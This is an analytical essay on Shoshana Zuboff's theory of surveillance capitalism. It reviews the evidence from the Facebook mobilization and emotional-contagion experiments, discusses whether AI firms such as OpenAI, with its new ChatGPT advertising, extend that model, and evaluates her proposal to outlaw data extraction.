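# Shoshana Zuboff on surveillance capitalism, instrumentarian power and AI

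## What are surveillance capitalism and instrumentarian power, and how good is the evidence for them?

Shoshana Zuboff is a social scientist and professor emerita at Harvard Business School who studies how digital technology shifts knowledge and power from some people to others. Her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) grew out of years of fieldwork in paper mills and other workplaces that were introducing computers. A computer that automates a task can also produce a record of it, a capacity Zuboff called "informating". She told the columnist John Naughton in *'The goal is to automate us'* (2019) that the new information set off conflicts over who knows, who decides who knows, and who decides who decides. *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) extends those questions from the workplace to everyday life.

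Surveillance capitalism is Zuboff's name for an economic order that takes human experience as free raw material for predicting, selling and shaping behaviour. It gives the companies at its centre what she calls instrumentarian power, the power to know and shape what people do through digital devices, without using violence or needing people to believe in anything. The two ideas rest on different evidence. Companies plainly collect the data and sell predictions made from them, but it is much less clear how far they can shape behaviour. The best-known cases in her book involve rather small effects, or effects that nobody measured properly.

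### From experience to prediction

The mechanism starts with something a person does, such as searching for running shoes. The search engine records the query and the clicks that follow. Part of that record improves the service, because clicks show which results were useful. But the record also includes the time, the place, the misspellings and the page the person visited next. Zuboff calls whatever the service does not need behavioural surplus. In *Caveat Usor*, a later book chapter, she includes even users' exclamation marks and the colour saturation of their photographs. Machine-learning systems use patterns in the surplus to estimate what people will do, and businesses buy these estimates, which Zuboff calls prediction products. On this account, the person who searched is neither the customer nor, despite the old saying about free services, the product. In *Book Review*, the organisation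 scholar Ella Hafermalz (2021) highlights the book's harsh comparison of the user to the carcass that ivory poachers leave behind.

Google is the founding case. In its first years the company used its search logs to improve search, and it had many users but very little revenue. Then the dot-com bubble burst, investors grew impatient, and around 2001 Google's leaders gave up their declared dislike of advertising. Until then advertisers had chosen which search terms their ads would appear beside. Google now used its logs to estimate how likely a user was to click on a given ad, which let it earn more from the same ad space. If an advertiser pays one dollar per click, showing an ad with a 1 per cent chance of a click earns Google one cent on average. An ad with a 3 per cent chance earns three cents at the same price per click. By Zuboff's figures, Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001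 to $3.2 billion in 2004, the year it first sold shares to the public.

Google's enormous growth coincided with the arrival of targeted advertising, but the figures don't isolate how much the surplus data contributed, since Google was also gaining users and advertisers in those years. The definition of surplus is also imprecise. A company can always argue that one more kind of data improves the service, particularly if it counts "relevant" advertising as part of the service, so someone else has to decide which data the service needs.

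Competition then drives companies to gather more data. Predictions improve with both the amount and the variety of data, so collection spread from desktop computers to phones, cars, thermostats and loudspeakers. The contentious step in the argument is that companies then begin to intervene to make their predictions come true, since a customer who is paying for an outcome has little reason to care whether the company foresaw it or caused it. They might time a "buy" button for the end of a run, when the runner feels good, or stop a car remotely when an insurance payment is late. Zuboff calls the resulting gains "economies of action". In *High tech is watching you*, an interview with Laidler (2019), she described a shift from monitoring people to what data scientists call "actuating".

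Hafermalz found this step hard to follow as a business model. She asks who is selling what to whom, and how anyone would tell the modified behaviour from the original. Her complaint seems fair for ordinary online advertising, where the advertiser buys a chance to influence someone. It is weaker where the buyer pays only once the person has acted.

Zuboff insists that computers do not by themselves produce surveillance capitalism. "Surveillance capitalism is not technology," she told Naughton; it needs digital technology, but digital technology is easy to imagine without it. Google's history is her best support, since the company held the same kind of logs before 2001 and used them only to improve search. When Eric Schmidt, then its chief executive, said in 2009 that search engines retain information for some time, Zuboff objected that he was presenting a commercial choice as a technical fact.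 The distinction matters politically because legislators can forbid a business practice, whereas people tend to resign themselves to a technology. But Zuboff blurs it when she writes of the "iron laws" of this economic order, and so attributes to the economics some of the inevitability she denies to the technology.

### Power that does not need belief

*Big other* (Zuboff, 2015), an article that preceded the book, introduced the term "Big Other" for the network of connected devices and software through which instrumentarian power works. The term plays on George Orwell's Big Brother, but Zuboff chose it to steer readers away from that comparison. She thinks people who call Google totalitarian are using a word from the last century and will prepare for the wrong danger.

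Zuboff describes totalitarianism as a political project that rules by terror and demands inner belief as well as obedience. Instrumentarian power, by contrast, grew out of a market. It modifies behaviour to produce predictable results that somebody will pay for, and it does so without violence or camps. "There's no gun involved," she told the journalist Julia Angwin (2021) in *Understanding the Threat of "Surveillance Capitalism"*. What users think matters commercially only as a clue to what they will do, so someone who despises Facebook and says so there every day is still a good source of data. Zuboff calls this radical indifference.

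The contrast is less clear when politicians are the customers. Zuboff told Angwin that anyone with enough money and skill can lease the apparatus and redirect it slightly, from commercial to political ends. Her example was Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that exploited Facebook profiles for political campaigns. Hafermalz doubts that a disinterested Big Other is compatible with governments using the same tools to control populations. The theory still fits a campaign that only wants votes, because voting is behaviour, but it is a poor fit for a state that uses the data to find and punish the disloyal.

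Zuboff traces the psychology behind instrumentarian power to B. F. Skinner, the Harvard behaviourist, whom she knew when she was a graduate student. Skinner wanted psychology to study observable behaviour rather than inner life. He held that people's surroundings shape their behaviour, and that acts become more frequent when they are rewarded. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971) he treated individual freedom as a myth that stood in the way of a better society, which experts could build by redesigning people's circumstances. Zuboff accepts Skinner's account of how behaviour can be shaped but rejects his view of human beings. In her account, connected devices supply the apparatus he lacked, since sensors can observe people all day and software can deliver the rewards. Companies use these devices to produce the outcomes their customers order, rather than to serve the common good as Skinner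 intended.

Zuboff devotes a whole chapter to the work of Alex Pentland of the MIT Media Lab, her modern counterpart to Skinner. His group designed badges that track how employees interact. Hafermalz raises a good question about whether employees can't just take the badges off or fool them. A behaviourist theory of power depends on conditioning working on people who have other things on their minds, and whether it does has to be measured.

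### What the experiments measured

Between 2012 and 2015 Zuboff interviewed 52 data scientists from 19 companies, and she also studied patents, earnings calls and executives' speeches. This material is good evidence of what companies were trying to do. The most important cases for judging what they achieved are a phone game and two experiments on Facebook users.

The first experiment took place on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, randomly divided every adult American who opened Facebook that day into three groups. About 60 million people saw a banner that encouraged them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and up to six pictures of friends who had already clicked it. Some 611,000 saw the banner without the pictures of friends,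 and 613,000 saw no banner. The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records, so they did not have to rely on people's own reports of whether they had voted.

Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the banner with their friends' faces than among those who saw no banner. The standard error was 0.17 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or as high as about 0.7 points. The banner without faces had no effect. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends of the people who saw it, together 0.14 per cent of the voting-age population.

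The result has held up reasonably well. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election with 15 million matched users. The raw difference in turnout, 0.17 percentage points, could not be distinguished from chance. Adjusting for who had voted in 2010 raised it to 0.24 points (95 per cent interval 0.03 to 0.44). They estimated that the message brought out 270,000 extra voters, two thirds of them friends of people who had received it.

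These numbers support Zuboff's worry if it is about swaying elections, but not if it is about controlling individuals. Of every thousand people who saw the faces, a net four more voted. But George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes, as Bond and colleagues point out. A company that showed such a banner only to people who leaned towards one party might decide a close election, and outsiders would have trouble finding out. The researchers did not target people by party. They tested social pressure at a very large scale, without using prediction products: everyone in a group got the same message, and the friends' faces were chosen at random from those who had clicked.

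The second experiment caused the greater scandal. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for one week in January 2012 and reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). For one group, software left out a share of friends' posts that contained positive words, and for another it left out a share of those with negative words. Control groups lost a comparable share of posts at random. Each condition had about 155,000 people, and the researchers measured the proportion of positive and negative words in the posts that people wrote themselves.

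Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts was 0.1 percentage points lower and the share of negative words 0.04 points higher. Among those who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words was 0.07 points lower and the share of positive words 0.06 points higher. These effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. The participants wrote roughly 200 words each that week, so the largest effect amounts to one missing positive word for every five people. It isn't certain that anyone's mood changed, because someone whose feed looks gloomy may simply hold back a cheerful post. People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote about 3 per cent less overall, a larger effect that may be of more interest to a company that depends on what users post.

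Facebook had not told the participants about the experiment. Inder Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that published the study, wrote in an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's data collection may not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. He also noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on human subjects. This lack of disclosure supports Zuboff's argument more than the effect sizes do. A company rearranged what nearly 700,000 people read, and the public learned of it because the researchers chose to publish.

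Changing what people see does not reliably change what they think. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a later field experiment in which researchers altered how much participants saw from politically like-minded sources and found that this exposure did not polarize them. None of these studies involved conversational AI, but researchers have since tested its ability to persuade people separately.

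Pokémon Go comes closest to a market in behaviour itself. Players of the game, released in 2016, walk around real streets to catch creatures that appear on their phones. Its developer, Niantic, started inside Google. Fortune (2016) reported a deal that turned nearly 3,000 McDonald's restaurants in Japan into places where players could collect supplies or stage battles. Sponsors paid by the visit, at less than 50 cents per person per day, according to PYMNTS's *Niantic Charges Pokémon GO Sponsors Up To 50 Cents Per Visitor*. Hafermalz's question about who sells what is easy to answer here, because Niantic sold players' visits to sponsors.

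How many of them would have walked through it anyway is another matter. A Niantic executive spoke of 500 million visitors to sponsored places, and of 2,000 a day at each participating McDonald's at the game's peak. Those are the seller's own figures, from an interview whose quoted price per visit Niantic afterwards corrected. There was no control group. Some of the visitors were presumably on their way to lunch, and a visit is not yet a purchase. Zuboff describes the players as herded without knowing it. That may hold for some of them, but the arrangement was hardly a secret, and the game's own site later advertised one like it in *Catch Pokémon at McDonald's in the United States!*

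### Does Zuboff believe the sales pitch?

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and longtime campaigner with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, thinks Zuboff is too ready to believe what technology companies tell advertisers. In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*, Doctorow (2020) writes that critics rightly distrust nearly everything these companies say about themselves, but believe their promises to advertisers that the product works. In his view, the result is a theory built around a "mind-control ray out of a 1950s comic book". He argues that heavy spending by advertisers is weak evidence that the product works, because they may share a delusion or have nowhere else to go. He prefers the second explanation. A company that dominates search or social networking can decide what people find and whom they can reach without any special insight into their minds. Doctorow wants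 such companies made smaller, and *Digital life doesn't have to be this way* (Larkin, 2026) shows him still arguing against monopoly this autumn.

Hafermalz, who works in Zuboff's field, makes a similar complaint. She wished *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* included notes by a computer scientist to temper claims that come from vendors' publicity. For her 1988 book, Zuboff had made visits over several years and watched the technology fail and people work around it. Google and Facebook allow no such access, and the later book contains little about the dull, error-prone side of prediction.

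The objection applies to Zuboff's strongest statements. She told Naughton that these processes "eliminate any possibility of self-determination", and the experiments show nothing close to that. She told Angwin that the 2016 Trump campaign had used online manipulation to depress Black turnout and that "we know" it was effective, but she gave no estimate of how many of the people targeted would otherwise have voted, and the claim can't be established without one. Her evidence elsewhere also supports more modest conclusions than the ones she draws. In the same interview she conceded that predicting clicks is prediction "in a narrow realm". The chief data scientist of a drugstore chain, whom she quotes, spoke of getting perhaps five per cent of people to do something they otherwise would not have done. An effect of that size is worth a lot of money to a retailer, but it leaves the behaviour of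 about ninety-five per cent of customers unchanged.

However, Doctorow's caricature misses part of Zuboff's view. *Dark Facebook*, her comment on the emotional contagion study, took the worldwide anger at the study as a sign that "we are not passive". The best reply in her writings is the argument in *Caveat Usor* about epistemic inequality, the gap between what firms can learn about people and what people can learn about themselves and the firms. She argues that unequal knowledge about people produces unequal power over them, which can be true even if firms aren't very good at persuasion. Her opening case is Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer. Google searches for his name kept bringing up a foreclosure from years before. Google decided what strangers would learn about him first, without anyone manipulating him, and he had no say in it until the European Court of Justice gave him one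 in 2014.

In another example Zuboff gave to Laidler, breathing machines used by people with sleep apnoea secretly sent usage data to the patients' health insurers, which could use it to justify paying less. The patients lose money whether or not anyone can predict or change their future behaviour.

This seems to me a stronger argument than the talk of automating people, but it is less new. An insurer that cuts a payment is using a very old kind of power with better information, and we don't need Skinner or Big Other to explain it. The new part of the theory, the claim that companies can shape conduct at scale, still depends on effect sizes, and the companies own most of the data that could settle those. Facebook employees helped to design and run both of the Facebook experiments, and no outsider could have carried out either one without the company's help. Zuboff can fairly cite this as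 an example of epistemic inequality, but it can't replace the missing measurements. Those might as easily show that advertising works less well than the companies claim as confirm her fears.

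## Why does Zuboff say AI is surveillance capitalism continuing, and does that fit today's AI companies?

Zuboff's case is mostly about where AI came from and who owns it. She argues that the leading companies built it from human data they took without asking, and that a handful of them own the computers and employ the scientists the work requires. Much of this is right, but it doesn't explain how AI companies make money, and the newer ones seem to do that differently. In late 2026, advertising brought in only about a twentieth of the revenue of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Most of the rest came from people and businesses paying to use its models.

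### Data, computers and scientists

Zuboff (2022) gives the fullest version of the argument in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy*, published in November 2022, days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. She divides two decades of surveillance capitalism into four stages. Companies first extract data about human behaviour in bulk and treat it as their property. Next they turn the data into knowledge, using machine learning on a scale few others can afford. They then use that knowledge to steer behaviour from a distance. In the last stage, they are strong enough to dictate terms to governments. Her example of the last stage is Covid-19 contact tracing. European health officials favoured centralised systems, but Apple and Google, which control the software on nearly all phones, imposed their own design.

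In her account, each stage makes the next one possible, so she treats disinformation and corporate control of AI as late effects of the original data extraction rather than as separate problems. The evidence for these links varies widely. Her main case for the third stage is again the 2016 Trump campaign's effort to depress Black turnout. Zuboff cites a fall in Black turnout of 5.3 percentage points in swing states, where the campaign reportedly concentrated its targeting, and 4.3 points elsewhere. She concludes that surveillance capitalism "tipped the scales for Trump". But turnout fell almost as much where there was less targeting, and Barack Obama was no longer on the ballot. The targeting might explain the remaining difference of about one point, though swing states may have differed in other ways. One point can decide a close election, but it is far smaller than the seven-point national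 drop she also offers as evidence of "unprecedented power".

AI belongs to the second stage. Zuboff observes that data about billions of people are worth little without machine learning, and that machine learning needs a great deal of data. Companies that already had the data could build better systems, which attracted more users and so brought in more data. She calls this "economies of learning", a term from the management researchers Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon. Healthcare is one of her examples of how the advantage spreads to other industries. Google was receiving about a billion health questions a day, 7 per cent of all its searches, and planned to build health services on them. A hospital has better records of its own patients, but it has nothing like Google's data on people who haven't yet seen a doctor.

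The same companies own many of the data centres used for AI. Google, Amazon and Microsoft built enormous ones for their own analyses and later rented them out to other AI developers. They also hired AI specialists. Zuboff cites an estimate that only about 10,000 people in the world had the relevant skills, and a count of 211 AI professors who took full-time or part-time jobs in industry between 2004 and 2018. By 2016, 57 per cent of new American computer science PhDs were going into industry and 11 per cent into tenure-track posts. Although 211 is a small number, professors train the next generation, and universities have had to ration places on computer science courses.

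Companies that employ most of the researchers also choose the questions. Zuboff quotes an academic who imagined a university studying how social media changes the way people think, while a social network studies whether people who post sad things use the product for longer. The companies also keep many of the answers private. Zuboff calls this control over what people study and who may learn the results "epistemic authority", and she thinks it extends to governments. In 2018 Congress set up a commission on AI and national security. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and its members included senior people from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. In its interim report, the commission warned that the government depended on commercial AI companies, which often thought government work wasn't worth the regulation and bureaucracy, a warning Zuboff reads as a threat.

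She says the harm at this stage is epistemic inequality. The idea behind it comes from the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who asked in the 1890s what would hold industrial societies together once religion and village life had lost their influence. His answer was the division of labour, because people who do different jobs need one another. But he warned that it becomes pathological when one side is too strong for the other to resist. Zuboff thinks the same is true of the division of learning, meaning who gets to know what, and that the companies have already made it pathological. People can't easily contest what the companies infer about them if they never see those inferences.

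ChatGPT complicates this because it gives people knowledge. Someone who pastes in a confusing letter from a hospital may finally understand it. Zuboff had already dismissed as "dogma" the idea that Big Tech democratises knowledge, and on her definition of inequality she has a point. The company has received very private information about the patient, who has learned about an illness but nothing about the company. Still, a measure of inequality that excludes what the patient learned leaves out most of the reason people use chatbots.

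ChatGPT is also hard to reconcile with the second stage itself. Zuboff had called the giants' advantage "impregnable" unless democratic governments intervened. Within days, OpenAI released the chatbot, which alarmed Google. OpenAI was not one of the five giants she names, and it had no search engine, phone or social network of its own. It had trained its models largely on books and text from the public web, and had not needed two decades of click logs.

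It did need computers, and got them from Microsoft. Critical Takes' *Knowledge predators* (2026), a review of Cecilia Rikap's book *The Rulers*, describes a general pattern in which Microsoft, Google and Amazon each control an "ecosystem" of smaller organisations that they don't own. If that is right, the concentration Zuboff described has survived, but it rests more on computing power than on behavioural data. Microsoft got rich by selling software, not by predicting what people would click on. So the first stage did not produce the second in quite the way she claims, and a ban on extracting behavioural data would leave much of the cloud companies' power in place.

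### From ChatGPT to chatbot advertising

Since then Zuboff has repeatedly reached the same conclusion about AI, but on different grounds. The Irish Times' *Privacy has been extinguished. It is now a zombie*, a reprint of a Financial Times interview from January 2023, contains her early reaction to ChatGPT. She said it had shocked people into recognising how far AI had come with virtually no law to constrain it, and argued that its development had relied on stealing human data. She did not object to the technology itself, and allowed that societies might use data and prediction for the common good. When she spoke of an "expansion" of surveillance capitalism in that interview, she was referring not to AI but to Apple's attempt to reduce Google's reach.

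By September 2024 her main concern was ownership. Harvard Magazine's *Ending Surveillance Capitalism* reports that she told a Harvard forum there would never be AI for the public good while "this oligopoly owns and operates the entire market structure". A student had asked whether European law was stifling AI, and Zuboff replied that "innovation" was a dog whistle for passing no laws. She believed millions of talented people were waiting for a chance to use AI on disease and the climate, outside the structures the large companies had made. She also compared training AI on books, newspapers, music and artists' voices to the early taking of personal data, and called it stealing.

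The 2024 US presidential election gave Zuboff a further, political reason for her view. In *Notes from the New Frontier of Power*, her introduction to a series of essays from early 2025, she wrote that the leading companies were now openly putting their power over information at the service of an illiberal president, and that in return they wanted protection from any democracy that tried to regulate them. In 2022 she had described this "fusion scenario" as the most treacherous possibility, and she now thought it had arrived.

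The clearest statement that AI continues surveillance capitalism is the headline of a December 2025 El País interview with Zuboff, which calls AI surveillance capitalism "continuing to evolve and expand". Zuboff gave an economic reason in *I Love Surprise*, a commentary for Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center. She wrote that Google and OpenAI were both moving into "personalized" advertising, and that OpenAI was doing so because it needed new revenue to offset its vast expenses. The commentary appears to date from January 2026, since it mentions a day for data privacy and the advertising tests that OpenAI was about to begin. The surprise in its title is a survey finding that 88.8 per cent of more than 5,000 voters aged 16 to 24, in five countries, ranked privacy as the most important of ten human rights.

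Only the argument about advertising concerns how AI companies make money. A company could scrape its training data, belong to an oligopoly and have allies in the White House without selling predictions about anyone.

Her language has also hardened. The full headline of Zuboff's (2026) July essay for El País, *They steal our data, they steal our democracy*, calls technology company leaders "totalitarians-for-profit". Editors often write headlines, so the phrase may not be hers, but she used to warn people against calling Google totalitarian. If the companies now work for a government that wants to enforce a political creed, her old distinction between instrumentarian and totalitarian power is harder to maintain.

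Zuboff has not yet published a book-length treatment of this argument. Booksellers first listed her next book, still untitled, for September 2026. Its publisher, Profile Books, then gave a date in March 2027, and a later listing gives May 2027. The publisher describes it as a book about surveillance capitalism and democracy and doesn't mention AI.

### Is training a model the same kind of theft?

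Zuboff uses the word "stealing" both for the extraction of behavioural surplus and for training AI on other people's work. In both cases, companies took material without asking, treated it as free and claimed what they made from it as their own. Zuboff describes the extraction of behavioural surplus as "a hidden taking without asking", which also fits AI training fairly well, since many writers found out only afterwards that their books had gone into a training set.

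But training a model on a novel differs from profiling the novelist. When she uses a search engine, the search company can log her queries, infer that she is pregnant or short of money, and let advertisers bid for her attention on that basis. (The advertising industry's list of nearly 400 categories for profiling users includes both "Pregnancy" and "Personal Finance".) She never told anyone she was pregnant or short of money and may not know that the company has inferred it, and the inferences are valuable because they are about her. An AI company that copies her novel takes something she wanted people to read. The novel is one of millions of texts from which the model learns how sentences and stories are constructed, and the company has no particular interest in what she will buy next week. Her complaint is that nobody asked or paid her, and that the model may compete with her.

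A licence fee would largely settle the complaint about the novel. It would do little about the search logs, because Zuboff objects to what the company knows about the person and can do with that knowledge, and the company would know just as much after paying the novelist for her data.

The legal position differs too. At the Harvard forum Zuboff added that stealing "is a crime", but in 2022 she had called the extraction of behavioural data "illegitimate, illicit and perfectly legal". Her charge of theft over behavioural data was therefore a moral one, and a demand for new law. Copyright law already covers books and music, though American courts have not settled when training AI on them without permission breaks it.

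There is some overlap. Scraped web pages contain personal posts as well as published work, and Zuboff quotes Privacy International, a campaign group, which argues that generative AI was founded on the exploitation of users' personal data. The overlap is greatest in conversations with a chatbot. If the company trains on them, what someone confides is both training text and a record of that person.

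Assistants that read private email and files raise the same problem. According to Zuboff, Google is extending its use of personal data to Gmail, Drive and Google Chat for users who opt in. An assistant that searches your email for a flight time is using data the service needs, so that data isn't behavioural surplus by her definition. It becomes surplus if Google keeps it and uses it to choose advertisements. Users can't easily tell which is happening, and Zuboff worries that a moment's inattention to the settings will expose very personal material. Her worry is reasonable because Google depends on advertising, though asking users to opt in is much better than taking their data secretly, as she says Google did in its early years.

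### What do AI companies sell?

The continuity is easy to see at Google, which built the first major business on behavioural surplus and is now adding AI to the same products and selling advertising to the same customers. OpenAI is a better test of Zuboff's claim because it started without an advertising business.

OpenAI now has an advertising business. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on 31 August, announced that ChatGPT's advertising revenue had reached an annualised $1 billion less than 200 days after ads launched, with tens of thousands of advertisers. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief put the figure at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November.

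OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Advertising was therefore 4 per cent of revenue using the pre-holiday advertising figure and 6 per cent using the later one. The lower percentage is probably the better guide, because the higher one annualises sales from a shopping peak.

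The other pillars that OpenAI lists are consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, and usage-based charges for developers. These customers are mostly buying work. A law firm might pay for a draft contract, or a software company for a repaired program. A language model produces text by predicting which word comes next, but predicting the next word of a contract is different from predicting what the lawyer will do. The lawyer or the firm is also the customer, and can stop paying if the drafts are bad. In Zuboff's account of surveillance capitalism, users don't have that power over the company because somebody else is paying.

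Even if advertising made up only a twentieth of OpenAI's income, it could still shape the version of ChatGPT that most people use. OpenAI says advertising supports the free tier, which helps keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week, and most of them presumably pay nothing. Advertising now earns the company only about $2 to $3 a year per weekly user, so it has plenty of room to try for more.

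OpenAI describes ChatGPT to advertisers as the place "where decisions take shape", with users who are choosing software, planning a renovation or looking for a job. This is close to what Zuboff means by a market in future behaviour. Somebody planning a renovation with a chatbot may reveal much more than a search query would, including the budget, the deadline and a disagreement with a spouse. But an advertisement for kitchen tiles that appears because the user has just asked about kitchen tiles requires no behavioural surplus, and resembles the search advertising Google sold before 2001. If the system chooses the advertisement because of something the user mentioned last month, that is the business Zuboff describes. The revenue figures don't separate these two kinds of advertising.

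They also do not show that the advertisements work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that days before OpenAI's announcement, advertising agencies were saying on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results from the advertisements. Doctorow's warning against reading too much into advertisers' spending applies here.

The best argument for Zuboff's thesis is probably OpenAI's direction. The company's situation recalls Google's just before it turned to targeted advertising. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's revenue was flat for the two months to the end of November, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below its own projections. A company in that position, with a billion people telling it what they want, has strong reasons to make more use of what they say. The important difference is that Google in 2001 had very little other income, while OpenAI has some $47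 billion a year from customers who pay for the product itself. It would put some of that at risk if they came to think the product was being used to sell them things. It is hard to say whether that risk is enough to hold OpenAI back, and I wouldn't treat a share of 4 per cent after less than a year as reassuring.

Zuboff's 1988 book on computers in the workplace may be a better guide than her later theory to AI companies that sell completed work to businesses. If a company buys an AI agent to process its invoices, the clerk who used to process them has the most to lose. The 2022 paper returns briefly to work. Zuboff cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who finds that companies choose to use AI to cut labour costs excessively and take the skill out of jobs, though the technology doesn't require it. She also points to workers in poorer countries who label training data and moderate content for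 what she calls starvation wages. The companies have a great deal of power over all these people, and can use it without predicting or selling anyone's behaviour.

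## What does she want the law to do, and would it work?

Zuboff wants legislators to outlaw the secret mass extraction of human data, not just regulate it, which she calls abolition. A ban could probably end much of the tracking behind targeted advertising. But several of the other harms she blames on extraction would remain, and she hasn't said exactly what companies would have to stop doing. The European Union, whose laws once gave her great hope, is loosening its rules on personal data.

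### The argument for a ban

In her 2022 paper, Zuboff reasons roughly like this:

1. Disinformation, the loss of privacy and corporate control of AI are all effects of one business, the extraction of data about human behaviour.
2. A law against one of these effects leaves the business running, so the effect returns.
3. Rules cannot make the business safe, because it is "innately catastrophic" for democratic societies.
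4. Democratic governments, and nobody else, have the authority to end it.

She concludes that lawmakers should abolish data extraction and rebuild digital services on some other basis. She calls it a "category error" to treat the harms as separate crises, each with its own specialists and remedies. According to a summary by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, she told the Financial Times that the "Balkanisation" of reform had left experts on privacy, disinformation and democracy each missing the source of the harm. She also has no faith in self-regulation. She told Naughton that asking these companies for privacy is like asking Henry Ford to make each Model T by hand.

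Her argument depends mostly on the first premise, and disinformation is a good test of it. In *Democracy Can Still End Big Tech's Dominance Over Our Lives*, Zuboff (2022) explains that platforms need people's attention because attention produces data. Their software can't distinguish true posts from false ones, and false ones are often better at holding attention. Moderators can remove a false story, but that doesn't change the system that spread it.

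That account is plausible, but most of the mechanism would work without behavioural surplus. A company that kept no profiles of its users could still sell advertisements next to their posts, much as newspapers sell them next to articles. It would still earn more if people stayed longer, and it could still put the most-clicked posts at the top. If targeting works as well as Zuboff believes, a ban would make the company earn less from that extra time, but it would still have a reason to keep people on the site.

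Her Covid example raises a similar difficulty. After a ban, Apple and Google would still control the software on phones, so they could still impose their own design for contact tracing. The premise therefore holds well for privacy, only partly for disinformation, and badly for this kind of control.

### Child labour, slavery and kidneys

The summary printed above Zuboff's July 2026 essay compares abolition with the ending of child labour and slavery. She has made such comparisons for years. Hackett (2019), in *Harvard Economist Calls for Outlaw of Online Advertising Markets*, reported that Zuboff called on governments at a conference in Paris to outlaw these markets as they do the trade in organs, babies or slaves.

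The comparisons show that governments can close down a business even when it is legal, profitable and deeply entrenched. They also show why Zuboff isn't satisfied with consent forms, since a factory may not employ a seven-year-old even if the child agrees. But they can't show that collecting someone's search history is as serious a wrong. That would take evidence of harm, and the evidence that companies can control people's behaviour is weak.

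Child labour is also an awkward precedent for Zuboff, who contrasts abolition with regulation, because governments largely ended it by regulating it. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, limited the hours of older children and appointed inspectors. Later laws raised the ages and covered more workplaces. Each law had to define who counted as a child and which work it covered.

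Her comparison with the organ trade may be the most useful. Most countries ban buying kidneys but allow people to donate them, so transplants continue. A similar data law would let people give information to a doctor or a map service but ban trade in it. The law would need to cover predictions as well as data, because a company like Google can sell advertisers access to the people it predicts will respond without selling the data itself.

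### What she has proposed

Zuboff's proposals are still general. She told the Paris conference that "we need laws that interrupt supply and demand". Such laws would interrupt supply by stopping companies from secretly taking data, and demand by closing the markets where they sell predictions of what people will do.

She also wants new rights that would let people decide what becomes data, who may share it and for what purpose (Perrigo, 2021, *Shoshana Zuboff on Building an Internet That Lets Democracy Flourish*). In *Caveat Usor*, Zuboff calls these "epistemic rights", meaning entitlements to learn and to know. She borrows the philosopher John Searle's argument that societies write a right into law only once something threatens it. For example, nobody has declared a right to breathe, and people needed no right to be forgotten while memories faded by themselves.

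Stanger remarks that Zuboff relied on these rights in a newspaper essay without defining them. *Caveat Usor* does define them, but a judge would struggle to decide a case using its definition. Zuboff says Mario Costeja González's victory over Google gave him back the right to know about his own past, so privacy did not conflict with a right to know. But someone thinking of hiring him as a lawyer might also want to know about the foreclosure, and a court has to choose between that person's interest and his.

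Costeja González's case also shows that the rights and the ban are separate remedies. Zygmuntowski (2022) points out in *Surveil and Control* that the information at issue was already online and that Google had not harvested it from users. A ban on extracting behavioural data would therefore not have helped him.

The obvious practical objection is that useful services need data. Zuboff agrees, but the data they need isn't what she calls behavioural surplus. She told Perrigo that data should become "a critical resource for people and society", used to improve towns, cure diseases and work on the climate crisis. New public institutions would make this possible.

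Her answer works for a map app that needs your location to give you directions, but less well when a use for the data emerges later or benefits someone else. Suppose a hospital's records reveal, ten years on, that a common drug damages the heart. The patients' treatment didn't require that analysis, and most of them never agreed to it, but few people would want to forbid it. Somebody has to be able to approve such uses, and Zuboff has not said who or by what test.

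### Europe's laws, and her loss of confidence in them

Zuboff can seem to have moved from supporting regulation to supporting abolition. In January 2021 she told Perrigo that the companies' systems "can be regulated", and she welcomed European proposals to audit the largest platforms. In May 2022, just after negotiators had agreed on the Digital Services Act, she wrote that the law "breaks the sound barrier of surveillance capitalism's aura of inevitability and invincibility". By November she was arguing that regulation could not produce the desired outcomes.

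But she had called for outlawing these markets in 2019, and even in the hopeful 2021 interview she said there was "no tweaking any of this". Her demand has stayed much the same, but she has become less confident that European law was a step towards it. Zuboff begins her July 2026 essay by recalling how Ursula von der Leyen, then about to lead the European Commission, came to Berlin in 2019 to give her a prize and promised citizens "rights and control over our own lives". Zuboff writes that von der Leyen "seemed to grasp her historical moment".

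Zuboff has always complained that European regulation does too little. In 2023, as The Irish Times reported, she cited figures showing that people in the United States had their location exposed 747 times a day, against 376 times in the EU. "It's better, but it's not nearly better enough," she said. The European figure still means an exposure about every four minutes. Other differences between the two advertising markets may explain some of the gap. If the law accounts for all of it, regulation has halved the number of exposures, which is as much an argument for stricter regulation as for abolition.

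European law already contains something close to her ban. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, requires companies to collect only the data they need for a stated purpose. Read strictly, this rules out much behavioural surplus. In practice, a company can define its purposes broadly and ask users to click "accept". The Digital Services Act goes further by banning platforms from using profiles to target advertisements at children, and from using sensitive data, such as religion or health, to target advertisements at anyone.

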